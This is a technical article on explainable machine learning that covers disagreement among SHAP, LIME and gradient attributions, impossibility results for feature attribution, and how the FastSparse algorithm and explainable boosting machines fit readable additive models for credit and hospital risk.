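Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then measured disagreement among LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as an input changes. One of the models was a neural network trained to predict from seven features whether COMPAS had rated a defendant high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Insufficient computation can't explain SHAP's disagreements with other methods here, because the team could calculate SHAP values exactly from all 128 subsets of the seven features. The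 methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a linear model adds 0.03 to the score for each year of age, and the patient is 40 in a hospital where the average age is 60. The gradient for age is 0.03. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 1.2. SHAP multiplies it by the distance from the average, which gives −0.6. All three correctly describe the same model. This may be why one of the data scientists complained that a bankruptcy had counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Even so, the applicant would have no way of knowing what each chart measured.

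Practitioners don't seem to know how to settle disagreements between explanation methods either. Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 25 people, 14 of whom said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favorite method, five had no way to settle them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The 86% without a principled approach are therefore just 12 people. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree. That would reduce some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both fail to identify what an applicant needs to change.

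A model's owner can manipulate post-hoc explanations, so a reassuring chart from a lender is weak evidence for a regulator who can't run the model independently.

### Can an attribution predict the effect of a change?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a class of methods that includes SHAP, users can't safely conclude from a positive attribution that raising the input would raise the output, or from a zero that the input doesn't matter. People often draw both conclusions. The class consists of methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and the background average and, when a model is purely additive, give each input an attribution that depends only on that input's own function.

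The central result of "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" is that a feature's attribution does not determine how the model behaves as that feature moves within a small interval around its current value. For any behavior in that interval and any attribution, some model has both. This is possible because a SHAP value depends on the model's outputs across the whole background data, much of which lies outside the interval. Someone can therefore get any chosen attribution by changing the model only outside the interval.

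If a rule for reading SHAP values reports a rise at least 80% of the time when a model's output would rise, then for some models it will also report a rise at least 80% of the time when the output would fall. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

A SHAP value can mislead even when the model has no interactions. A GAM's shape function for body temperature might be equally high at 35°C and 40°C, giving patients at those temperatures the same positive SHAP value. But a one-degree rise would lower the colder patient's score and raise the feverish patient's. The full shape function shows this difference, while a single SHAP value gives only the function's height at one point.

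The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to behave almost arbitrarily away from the case, which includes neural networks but not linear models. It also describes the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average above or below the feature's current value, and whether it was unusually sensitive to the feature. In almost every experiment, SHAP predicted the answers about as well as random guessing. On the tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, as one would expect of methods that look only near the case, but they were often no better than guessing. The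 experiments didn't cover boosted trees, a common kind of black box for tabular data.

People use SHAP to predict what changing an input would do, although a defender can fairly say that it only divides up a prediction among the inputs. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

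Anyone who can run the model can do better by changing the input and checking how the output changes. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Many tabular models can complete 20,000 runs in seconds.

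Another impossibility result is as much a problem for sparse GAMs as for explained black boxes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable and complete. Retraining may produce an equally good model that relies on the other of two similar inputs. A faithful ranking would then change, and a stable one would be wrong about one of the models. Avoiding both problems requires leaving the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The problem is most extreme with the lasso, which can give one input all the credit and the other none. This instability underlies Murdoch and colleagues' warning about which terms a model includes.

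### Tests on tabular data

It is hard to grade explanations of a black box because nobody knows the right answer. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing explanations of a model they could read directly. They trained an explainable boosting machine on an American health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack, then applied KernelSHAP and LIME to it as if it were a black box. With 500 samples, KernelSHAP's ranking of the inputs had a Kendall correlation of 0.870 with the model's own, meaning it put about 93% of pairs in the right order. LIME leveled off at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it had, and on average only about six of its top ten inputs were in the model's own top ten.

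The comparison covered overall rankings, not explanations for individual people, and used a single survey. Some of KernelSHAP's shortfall may also reflect a difference in convention, since SHAP has its own way of dividing the model's pairwise terms between inputs, but LIME's errors are harder to excuse.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested individual explanations on 32 datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Their main measure of faithfulness runs from −1 to 1 and compares each input's attribution with the change in the output after perturbing that input. They grouped the models into bands by predictive performance. On cases that every model got right, KernelSHAP's average faithfulness ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 across the bands and LIME's from −0.08 to 0.28.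 LIME's explanations were more stable than KernelSHAP's when the inputs changed slightly, so a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. The low faithfulness scores may be partly due to the settings, because each explanation used only 200 altered copies and LIME's neighborhood was very narrow.

A much simpler method, which replaces one input at a time with its average and records the change in output, scored between 0.81 and 0.94. Pereira and colleagues point out that this is nearly the same procedure as the test itself. The high score is therefore weak evidence of the method's general merit, but it shows how much a faithfulness score depends on what the test measures.

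Other results are more favorable to LIME and SHAP. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), both scored 0.79 for faithfulness on a neural network for tabular data, compared with 0.58 for random attributions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that both failed a faithfulness check only 6% of the time on California house prices, but on wine quality SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Both methods pick up real information about the model, but their reliability varies so much between datasets that good results elsewhere give a hospital or bank little reassurance.

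### Explanations with guarantees

Some explanations are provably correct. A logic-based explanation is a set of the case's input values that guarantees the model's decision, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the hospital flags patients whose risk is above 50%, which means a score above 0. The 40-year-old with healthy kidneys who is breathing 32 times a minute has a score of −1.1, so the hospital doesn't flag this patient. Being under 65 guarantees that decision, because creatinine and breathing can add at most 1.5 to the constant of −2.0.

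Boosted trees may contain hundreds of branches, so a computer has to do this reasoning. Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, did it for a model that predicts sudden death in people with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. Their program translates every path through the trees into a logical formula and starts with all 20 of the patient's inputs fixed. It then frees one input at a time and uses a solver to check whether any values of the freed inputs could change the predicted class. If none could, the input stays free; otherwise it goes back into the explanation.

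The explanations contained 6.3 inputs on average for low-risk patients and 3.9 for high-risk ones, and each took less than half a second to compute. The team tested each explanation on 100 artificial patients, keeping the values in the explanation and randomizing the rest. The predicted class never changed. When the team instead kept the ten inputs that LIME ranked highest, the class stayed the same about 98% of the time. With Anchors, a method that looks for short rules by sampling, it stayed the same 85% of the time for low-risk patients and 74% for high-risk ones. The test favors the logic-based method, since LIME isn't designed to find sets of values that guarantee a decision. Still, the logic-based explanations are a counterexample to the claim that an explanation of a black box must be unfaithful.

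The guarantee is narrow, though. One high-risk explanation consists of two heart measurements, 4.5 and 5.8, and a count of 11,094 premature heartbeats, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a patient with 11,095. The explanation also doesn't show how much each input matters or how close the patient was to the other class. In the hospital example, "under 65" is a correct explanation, but it leaves out the fast breathing that raised the patient's risk from 12% to 25%. "Creatinine below 1.5" is also correct on its own, and the order in which the program frees the inputs determines which of the two it returns. The guarantee applies to the model's prediction, which may itself be wrong. The Chagas model had an AUC of 0.95 in cross-validation, but the data covered only 120 patients, of whom 19 died suddenly, and the team chose the inputs using those same patients.

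A counterfactual explanation comes closer to what a refused applicant wants. Programs such as DiCE search for counterfactuals that change the inputs only slightly. In the lending example, the applicant with neither a job nor collateral would learn that getting both would lead to approval, which the two SHAP values of −0.125 don't show. With a small GAM, people can find counterfactuals by hand. The 70-year-old in the hospital example has a score of 0.3, so removing either the 0.6 for creatinine or the 0.5 for breathing 30 or more times a minute would bring the score below zero.

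Even a counterfactual that the lender has checked is certain only for the current model and the exact change described. The lender may retrain the model before the applicant reapplies. Real changes also tend to affect several inputs at once. For example, an applicant who sells a car to pay off a debt may lose the car as collateral. And a counterfactual doesn't explain how the model weighed the rest of the application.

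### SHAP as a debugging tool

Developers can use explanations with weaker guarantees because they can test whatever an explanation suggests. If SHAP gives a large value to a patient's record number, a developer can remove that column and retrain the model to check, losing an afternoon if the lead is false. For debugging, Bordt and von Luxburg recommend an extended version of SHAP that reports interactions separately instead of dividing them among the inputs. It can show how heavily a model relies on combinations of inputs, although precisely estimating interactions among as many as seven inputs required an impractical number of samples. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* uses attributions to watch for changes in a model's behavior before the true outcomes are known. This could help a lender that would otherwise have to wait years to see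 who defaults.

When calculated exactly, SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only method of its kind with a particular set of desirable properties. Neither fact ensures that a developer will find every fault. A large value is a good reason to investigate an input, but a value near zero doesn't rule out a problem, since interactions may have canceled out. To show that its model doesn't use an applicant's sex, a bank should change that entry, run the model again and compare the results.

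## How does FastSparse find a small model?

A bank can read a one-page model to check whether it uses an applicant's sex. But a short model that predicts well is hard to find, because there are too many candidates to try one by one. For the FICO credit data, there are about 10^45 ways to choose 19 of the 1,917 threshold features. FastSparse starts with a rough model and improves it one small change at a time. Much of its speed comes from ruling out useless changes before it has fully computed them.

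### The objective

FastSparse looks for the coefficients w that make this total as small as possible:

Σ loss(y_i, s_i) + λ0 × (number of nonzero coefficients) + λ2 × Σ w_j²

The first sum runs over the training cases. The model gives case i a score of s_i, and y_i is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The user chooses between two losses:

- logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(−ys))
- exponential loss: e^(−ys)

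Both losses are small when the score has the correct sign and large when it has the wrong sign and is far from zero. The 70-year-old in the invented hospital model has a score of 0.3, so the logistic loss is 0.55 if the patient dies and 0.85 if the patient survives.

If the ℓ0 penalty λ0 is 5, a new step has to lower the total loss by more than 5 to be worth adding. Because the loss is a sum and not an average, the same penalty becomes easier to overcome as the data grow. A step that lowers the loss by 3 on 5,000 patients would lower it by about 6 on 10,000 similar patients. The optional λ2 term slightly discourages large coefficients, and one of FastSparse's shortcuts depends on it.

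A user can't set FastSparse to produce a model with exactly 19 steps. Deng and Mazumder (2026) point out in *ParaDeAl* that methods with a penalty give up the direct control over the number of features that a fixed limit would provide. Analysts instead run FastSparse with a range of λ0 values and pick a model from the results.

If the right set of features were known, finding the coefficients would be easy, because the loss is convex and any downhill path leads to its minimum. But the penalty for using a feature jumps from 0 to λ0 as soon as its coefficient leaves zero, so each set of features has its own minimum, and a computer may have to compare a great many of them. Although computers can sort a long list without trying every order, here a program can't safely judge features separately, because the value of one depends on which others are in the model. *Scalable First-order Method for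 Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) cites a 1995 paper by Natarajan for the result that choosing the best set is NP-hard.

### What the lasso does to the coefficients

The lasso avoids this difficulty because its ℓ1 penalty is convex, but it also shrinks coefficients. For a single coefficient w with loss ½(w − c)², the best value without a penalty is c. A penalty of λ1|w| moves that value towards zero by λ1, stopping at zero. An ℓ0 penalty with weight λ0 leaves it at c if |c| is at least √(2λ0), and otherwise sets it to zero.

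| Best value without a penalty | Lasso, λ1 = 0.3 | ℓ0 penalty, λ0 = 0.045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Both penalties remove the weakest term, but a doctor reading the lasso model would think the first risk factor matters much less than it does. Lowering λ1 would bring that factor's coefficient back towards 0.8 but would also return the weakest term to the model.

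Analysts can partly fix this by using the lasso only to choose the features and then refitting the coefficients without a penalty, but refitting doesn't correct a poor choice of features. According to the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), the lasso's guarantees essentially require that relevant and irrelevant features not be too strongly correlated.

Shrinkage can improve predictions on new cases, which is partly why Deng and Mazumder keep ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties alongside a strict limit on the number of features. But shrinkage is poorly suited to a model whose coefficients people will read.

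### One input, hundreds of columns

Threshold features create the kind of correlation that causes problems for the lasso. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are 65 or over and 49% are 66 or over. The columns for these two thresholds agree for 99% of patients, and their correlation is 0.98. An input with 200 different values produces a long series of such nearly identical columns.

The number of columns grows quickly. In the COMPAS data, seven inputs for 6,907 people became 134 columns. For a Dutch dataset of 20,000 offenders, Liu and colleagues limited two age inputs to 1,000 thresholds each and still had 2,024 columns. Columns for neighboring thresholds, such as 65 and 66, are nearly identical, so a search can easily stop at a threshold near the best one instead of finding it.

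### Changing one coefficient at a time

FastSparse begins with coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next. Suppose the hospital model has no age term yet and gives each of its 400 patients aged 65 or over a 10% risk of death. That implies 40 deaths, but 60 died. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the age coefficient is the expected number of deaths minus the actual number, or −20, so raising the coefficient above zero would lower the loss.

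The best coefficient is the one that raises the risk to 15%. That takes the log-odds from −2.20 to −1.73, so the coefficient should be 0.46. This is easy to work out only because all 400 patients started with the same risk. In general, there is no formula for the best coefficient under the logistic loss. FastSparse therefore replaces the loss curve with a parabola that touches it at the current coefficient and never falls below it:

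current loss + slope × d + ½ L d²

Here d is the change in the coefficient and L is the greatest possible curvature of the loss. Each patient to whom the feature applies contributes at most ¼ to the curvature, so L is 100 for the 400 older patients. The parabola is lowest at d = −slope/L = 20/100 = 0.2.

FastSparse then decides whether the new coefficient is worth its charge. If the coefficient would move to c, the parabola is ½Lc² lower at c than at zero. FastSparse keeps c if this covers λ0, which means

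|c| ≥ √(2λ0/L)

and otherwise sets the coefficient to zero. This thresholding rule comes from earlier work, including *Learning Sparse Classifiers* (2020) by Antoine Dedieu, Hussein Hazimeh and Rahul Mazumder.

The rule requires a larger coefficient for features that apply to few people. With λ0 at 5, a feature that applies to 400 patients needs a coefficient of at least 0.32, while one that applies to 40 patients needs at least 1.0. A sparse model can therefore leave out a real but moderate risk factor because it is rare, so a doctor shouldn't read the omission as evidence that the factor is harmless.

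Liu and colleagues prove that a step of this kind never passes the best value. In the example, the definition of L means that the slope can't change by more than 100 for each unit the coefficient moves, so a slope of −20 can't reach zero before the coefficient reaches 0.2. In practice the slope changes more slowly, so the best value is farther away. Repeated steps take the coefficient to 0.20, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.43, approaching the best value of 0.46.

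This caution can also keep out a feature that belongs in the model. If λ0 is 4, the smallest coefficient the rule allows is 0.28, so it rejects a first step of 0.2. According to the parabola, that step reduces the loss by only 2. But the best coefficient, 0.46, actually reduces the loss by 4.9, which is more than the penalty of 4 for adding the feature.

### Swapping features

Coordinate descent can also get stuck on the wrong threshold. Suppose the model has a step at age 65, but a step at 67 would fit better. Adding the step at 67 might lower the loss by less than the penalty for an extra step, since the model already has most of the benefit. Removing the step at 65 might raise the loss by more than the penalty it saves. In that case, no change to a single coefficient improves the model, even though swapping the two steps would.

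FastSparse therefore removes a feature from the model and looks for a better replacement. It ranks the features outside the model by how steeply the loss changes as each one's coefficient moves away from zero, and tries the steepest first. A swap keeps the number of features the same, so the penalty on that number doesn't change and only the loss matters. *Relax and Follow* (2026), which introduces a different method for ℓ0 problems, reports that adding a local search step improved the results of every method it compared on sparse logistic regression.

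A model that uses 19 of 1,917 features has 19 × 1,898 = 36,062 possible swaps, and computing the incoming feature's best coefficient for every one is slow. FastSparse tries to rule out, without computing that coefficient, each swap that can't improve the model.

To do this, it deliberately overshoots. The theorem guarantees that the ordinary step stops short of the minimum (or at most reaches it), so FastSparse doubles it and, if necessary, triples it. For the 400 older patients, the results are:

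| Age coefficient | Loss | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 173.98 | −20 |
| 0.4 (double step) | 169.18 | −3.12 |
| 0.6 (triple step) | 169.58 | +7.35 |

The slope of the loss changes sign between 0.4 and 0.6, so the minimum lies between them. A convex curve never drops below its tangents, so the loss can't be lower than the point where the tangents at 0.4 and 0.6 cross. They cross at a loss of 168.86, which is close to the true minimum of 169.08.

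Suppose the model had a loss of 168 on these patients before FastSparse removed the old feature. (The age coefficient doesn't affect the loss for anyone under 65.) The new feature can't bring the loss below 168.86, so FastSparse drops it. If the loss had been 170, the new feature might be better, and FastSparse would take up to ten ordinary steps to find a nearly optimal coefficient and then compare the losses.

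If the double step is past the minimum, FastSparse tries the midpoint between the single and double steps, which is one round of binary search. This leaves two points closer together on opposite sides of the minimum, so their tangents cross nearer to the curve.

Optimization researchers have used tangents in this way, under the name "cutting planes", since 1960. Liu and colleagues add a version for objectives with a λ2 penalty, which they call quadratic cuts. The penalty makes the curve bend upwards by at least a known amount, so a parabola can replace each tangent and give a higher bound. Even one point is enough to give a bound:

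lowest possible loss ≥ current loss − slope²/(4λ2)

If the loss is 50, the slope is 0.2 and λ2 is 0.001, the bound is 50 − 0.04/0.004 = 40. If the loss to beat is 39, FastSparse can reject the candidate immediately. If it is 45, the bound can't rule the candidate out. FastSparse makes this check first because it takes little computation, since the slope is already known from the ranking.

The one-point cut is weak when the slope is steep or λ2 is small. In the calculation above, the parabola reaches 40 only after the coefficient has moved by 100, which is too far for any sensible model. For the 400 older patients, the slope of −20 would give a bound of about −99,800, which is useless because the loss can't be negative. In such cases FastSparse has to use two points, as with the tangents.

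### Which feature to replace first

The order in which FastSparse tries to replace features also affects its speed. L0Learn, the older program it builds on, goes through the features in a fixed order and returns to the start after every successful swap. FastSparse counts how often it has failed to replace each feature and tries the ones with the fewest failures first. A feature that it has often failed to replace is probably important, so testing it again early is unlikely to help.

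Suppose a model has 19 features and only the last one is badly chosen. Its threshold needs three successive swaps to reach the best place. In a fixed order, the program tries all 19 features to find each of the three swaps, then tries 19 more times to confirm that nothing else helps, for 76 attempts in all. With the queue, the newly added feature has no failures and goes to the front, so the second and third swaps take one attempt each and the total falls to 40.

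The same idea works for linear regression. On a synthetic dataset with 2,000 features, the queue alone reduced the time to fit models for 100 values of λ0 from 184 to 117 seconds.

FastSparse stops after trying and failing to replace each feature. Liu and colleagues call the result "swap 1-OPT", meaning that no single exchange seems to improve it. Exchanging two features at once might still help. FastSparse can also miss a good single exchange, because it adjusts only the incoming feature's coefficient during the test and refits the others only after a success.

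### A formula for the exponential loss

With the exponential loss, FastSparse can calculate the best coefficient with a formula, so it doesn't need parabolas or cuts. The formula requires features with only two values, coded as 1 for yes and −1 for no. Threshold features meet this requirement.

Let H be the current total loss. Let d be the weighted error, the share of H that comes from cases where the feature disagrees with the outcome. For the feature "65 or over", these are older patients who survived and younger patients who died. Giving the feature a coefficient of w multiplies the loss by e^(−w) for each case where feature and outcome agree and by e^w for each case where they disagree. The new total is

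H × [(1 − d)e^(−w) + d e^w]

Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(2w) = (1 − d)/d, so the best coefficient is

w = ½ ln((1 − d)/d)

and the lowest possible loss is 2H√(d(1 − d)). The feature is worth adding if the loss falls by more than λ0. Solving for d shows that FastSparse should leave the feature out when d lies between

½ − √(λ0(2H − λ0))/(2H) and ½ + √(λ0(2H − λ0))/(2H)

Suppose H is 100, λ0 is 5 and a feature's weighted error d is 0.3. The limits on d are 0.344 and 0.656, so the feature's error is low enough for it to enter the model. Its coefficient is ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42. Adding it reduces the loss from 100 to 91.65, and this reduction of 8.35 exceeds the penalty of 5. If d were 0.35, the reduction would be only 4.6, and FastSparse would leave the feature out. A feature with an error above 0.656 is also useful, because a negative coefficient reverses its mostly wrong predictions.

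AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s that builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, uses the same formula for the coefficient. It doesn't penalize extra rules, so it isn't designed to produce a short model.

Coefficients from the exponential version need careful reading because the score under this loss is half the log-odds, so the probability is e^(2s)/(1 + e^(2s)). In the example, moving from no (−1) to yes (1) raises the score by 0.85 and the log-odds by 1.69. Someone who read the coefficient of 0.42 as the increase in log-odds would greatly underestimate the effect.

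Liu and colleagues see no clear disadvantage to the exponential loss, and note that minimizing it also maximizes a stand-in for AUC. But it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the logistic loss does. If a model gives a patient log-odds of 10, which means near-certain death, and the patient survives, the logistic loss is about 10, while the exponential loss is e^5, or about 148. If a clerk recorded the outcome wrongly, that one patient could have a large influence on the model. Hospitals with unreliable records therefore have a reason to prefer the logistic version, even though it is slower.

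### How fast and how accurate?

Liu and colleagues mainly compared FastSparse with L0Learn (Hazimeh, Mazumder and Tim Nonet, 2022), which also combines coordinate descent with a local search. They built FastSparse on L0Learn's code, so differences in speed should come from the new steps. They also tested the lasso and MCP, a penalty that shrinks large coefficients less than the lasso does. On the real datasets they used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four.

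FastSparse was generally 2 to 5 times faster than earlier methods for this problem, and the exponential version was about 4 times faster than L0Learn. On the FICO data, tangent cuts alone made FastSparse faster than L0Learn at every setting tested. Quadratic cuts reduced the time further when λ2 was 0.001, and the queue reduced it again. The lasso and MCP have a speed advantage because they don't handle a fixed charge, so the speed-up is only over other methods with an ℓ0 penalty.

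| Data | Cases | Threshold features | Exponential loss | Logistic loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO | 10,459 | 1,917 | 3.15 seconds | 5.95 seconds |
| Netherlands | 20,000 | 2,024 | 2.73 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

These times are for single models, and a few seconds' difference matters more when an analyst fits many. Trying 100 values of λ0 with five-fold cross-validation requires 500 fits, which take 25 minutes at 3 seconds each or 100 minutes at 12 seconds each.

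The FICO model with the exponential loss has 19 steps on 11 inputs, and its AUC is close to the black boxes' best of about 0.8. Its longest staircase is for an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk, where a higher number means a safer borrower:

| Outside risk estimate | Adds to the score for default |
| --- | --- |
| 63 or below | 0.81 |
| 64 to 70 | 0.62 |
| 71 to 74 | 0.49 |
| 75 to 83 | 0.26 |
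| 84 or above | 0 |

Doubling 0.81 gives a difference of 1.61 in log-odds. The odds of default are therefore about five times as high for an applicant with an estimate of 60 as for an otherwise identical applicant with an estimate of 85. The staircase moves in the direction a loan officer would expect, although nothing in the training forced it to.

The same model's largest coefficient, −0.77, also looks strange, because it applies when the number of months since the last credit inquiry is −8 or lower. The dataset uses negative numbers as codes for missing or unusable information, and Liu and colleagues didn't create separate features for missing values. FastSparse therefore treated the codes as ordinary numbers, and they helped to predict default. The model is short enough for a loan officer to spot the problem and ask about it.

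On the COMPAS and Netherlands data, FastSparse and L0Learn tied for the best accuracy, ahead of the lasso and MCP. On the FICO data, FastSparse was about as accurate as the other methods. The tie with L0Learn is unsurprising, since both programs minimize the same kind of objective with the same kind of search; FastSparse's advantage over L0Learn is that it runs faster.

Liu and colleagues used artificial data to test whether each method picks the right features, because nobody knows which features are right in real data. They generated five datasets, each with 800 training cases and 1,000 features, of which 25 affected the outcome. Neighboring features had a correlation of 0.9. They scored each method by its F1, which combines the share of chosen features that are correct with the share of correct features that the method chose. A method that picks 20 features and gets 15 of the 25 right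 scores 0.75 on the first, 0.6 on the second and 0.67 overall. FastSparse and L0Learn again tied, and both recovered the true features better than the lasso and MCP. Adding an ℓ2 penalty to the lasso, a common remedy for correlated features, didn't help much.

This test favors ℓ0 methods because exactly 25 features matter and all have the same coefficient. The true features are also 40 places apart, so they are almost uncorrelated with one another. Real risk factors seldom meet these conditions. The features were also continuous, so Liu and colleagues couldn't run the exponential version, and the test doesn't show how often FastSparse finds the right threshold among near-copies with a correlation of 0.98.

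### Proving that a model is the best

FastSparse doesn't show how far its model is from the best possible one. Liu and colleagues suggest that its tie with L0Learn could mean that both reached the optimum, but two similar searches could also stop at the same suboptimal model. In 2022, they also warned that exact solvers could take several days or run out of memory even on modestly sized problems. Exact methods have improved a great deal since then.

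Most programs that can prove a model is optimal use branch and bound. Suppose the best four-step hospital model found so far has a loss of 100. The program picks a feature, such as "65 or over", and divides the remaining models into those that include it and those that don't. It then calculates a lower bound on the loss in each group. If no model without the age step can have a loss below 103, the program discards that whole group without examining its members. It divides the other group by a second feature and continues. When no groups remain, it has proved that no model has a lower loss than the best one found. If it runs out of time while the lowest remaining bound is 98, it has still proved that the best model's loss is within about 2% of the minimum. This difference is called the optimality gap.

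The method depends on good bounds. Programs usually compute them by letting a feature be partly in the model, with a fraction z between 0 and 1. They also change the penalty on the feature's coefficient β from λ2β² to λ2β²/z, which penalizes a large coefficient heavily when z is small. This easier problem is convex, and its minimum is a lower bound on the original's.

Liu, Shafiee and Lodi found a much faster way to solve it. On a drug-discovery dataset with 1,150 compounds and 91,598 features, their program took 91 seconds to prove that it had found the best logistic model with up to 15 features. A harder artificial problem with 16,000 features took 626 seconds. A year later, *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) extended the method from the first group to every later subdivision. The extended method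 still couldn't finish the hardest problem from Santander, a bank, within two hours, but it narrowed the gap to 0.01%.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) then used graphics processors to examine many groups at once. Its program finished the same Santander problem, which allows ten features out of 4,735, in 52 seconds, while the version that examined one group at a time took 3,901 seconds. The program closed the gap on every reported problem. The slowest was an artificial one with just 500 cases and 500 features, which took 4,348 seconds and required examining 3.76 million groups. Smaller problems in this series were harder because they had fewer cases to distinguish good features from bad ones.

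These results don't yet show that exact methods can replace FastSparse for additive models. The main tests didn't use threshold features, which include long runs of nearly identical features. Most also set λ2 to 1, compared with 0.001 or less in FastSparse's main speed tests, and a larger λ2 makes the bounds tighter. All three projects limit the number of features directly instead of penalizing each one. For the penalized form, *A Generic Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for ℓ0-Penalized Problems* (2025) describes an exact method, and *El0ps* (2025) provides a Python toolbox.

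An approximate method can also help an exact one by supplying a good starting model, which lets branch and bound discard more groups early. Researchers have used L0Learn's solutions this way. A hospital could use FastSparse while deciding which inputs and restrictions make sense, then run an exact solver overnight on the final version.

A proof of optimality covers only the training data and the chosen objective. The best model for last year's patients may not be the best for next year's, and the proof can't correct for a mistyped creatinine value or a missing-value code that the program reads as a number. Its main benefit is that it rules out the search as the cause of bad predictions. If a provably optimal model with 15 steps predicts badly, the analyst knows that it needs more steps, better inputs or a different form.

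Approximate methods are getting faster too. Deng and Mazumder's program, which also uses graphics processors, ran up to 15 times faster than the best conventional programs on problems with more than 100,000 features, with almost identical accuracy. However, it handles linear regression, while Liu and colleagues designed FastSparse for yes/no outcomes.

### Using the software

FastSparse is free and has interfaces for R and Python. The Python package is called "fastsparsegams" on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. FastSparse's commands are almost the same as L0Learn's, so L0Learn's documentation covers most of them. The code repository includes a function that turns continuous inputs into threshold features and a notebook for drawing the staircases.

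Maintenance seems to have slowed. Ecosyste.ms' *fastSparse* page, which copies information from the repository, shows no changes between November 2023 and April 2025, and the to-do list still included problems installing the package on Windows. Version 0.1.2 on PyPI has ready-made files for Python 3.7 to 3.11 on Linux and Mac, so people with newer versions may have to build it themselves. A hospital or bank that wants to depend on FastSparse for years should plan to maintain the training code, although the finished model needs no special software because anyone can put its 19 steps in a spreadsheet.

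## What other methods fit readable additive models?

FastSparse produces short models because it penalizes every step in the model. Other programs also fit additive models, ranging from five whole-number points to a hundred dense graphs. Their developers call nearly all of these models interpretable, so a doctor or loan officer choosing between them should compare how much there is to check in each.

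### How an explainable boosting machine learns

*InterpretML* (2019) introduced a free software package, also called InterpretML, that includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The EBM first sorts each input's values into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. Each input's shape function is a list with one number per bin, and every number starts at zero.

*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage, cyclic boosting. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay, and the current predictions are on average 2 days too short for patients aged 65 or over and 1 day too long for younger ones. The program grows a small decision tree using only age, which splits at 65 and gives corrections of +2 and −1. It applies only a fraction of each correction, 4% by default, so the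 values in the bins for older patients rise by 0.08 and the others fall by 0.04. It then recalculates the errors, grows a tree on the next input, and returns to age after going through all the other inputs. Because each tree uses only one input, the model is still a sum of single-input functions.

If nothing else changed, 17 visits to age would remove half of the error and 100 visits would remove all but 2%. Making such small corrections keeps the order of the inputs from mattering much. For example, the records might list age both in years and in months, and age should add 0.8 to the score. If each visit corrected the whole error, whichever column came first would get the full 0.8. At 4% a visit, the first column ends up with about 0.41 and the second with 0.39. FastSparse would normally keep only one of them, because using both would add a second penalty for the same information.

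The program repeats the procedure on different random samples of the data and averages the resulting shape functions. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the manual page for continuous outcomes, lists 16 repeats as the default, while its tuning guide lists 14. Each repeat sets aside 15% of the cases to decide when to stop training, and the spread between repeats provides error bars for the graphs. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a prediction takes only lookups and addition, so even an EBM that took hours to train predicts almost instantly.

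In February 2024 InterpretML changed its default training method. The program still takes some steps through the inputs in a fixed order, but it now takes about ten times as many on whichever input is expected to improve the model most. It also smooths the graphs early in training. The project warns that these changes may alter the graphs, so a hospital that retrains its model after a software update could get a different age curve from the same patient data.

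The fixed order also helps with privacy. Nori and colleagues built a version of EBMs that adds random noise during training, to limit what anyone can learn from the model about a particular patient. Such methods need more noise for every decision that depends on the data, and with a fixed order, the choice of input doesn't depend on the data. At a moderate privacy setting, the private EBMs had an average AUC of 0.88 on four datasets, compared with 0.62 for private boosted trees and 0.56 for private logistic regression.

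### Why its graphs are dense

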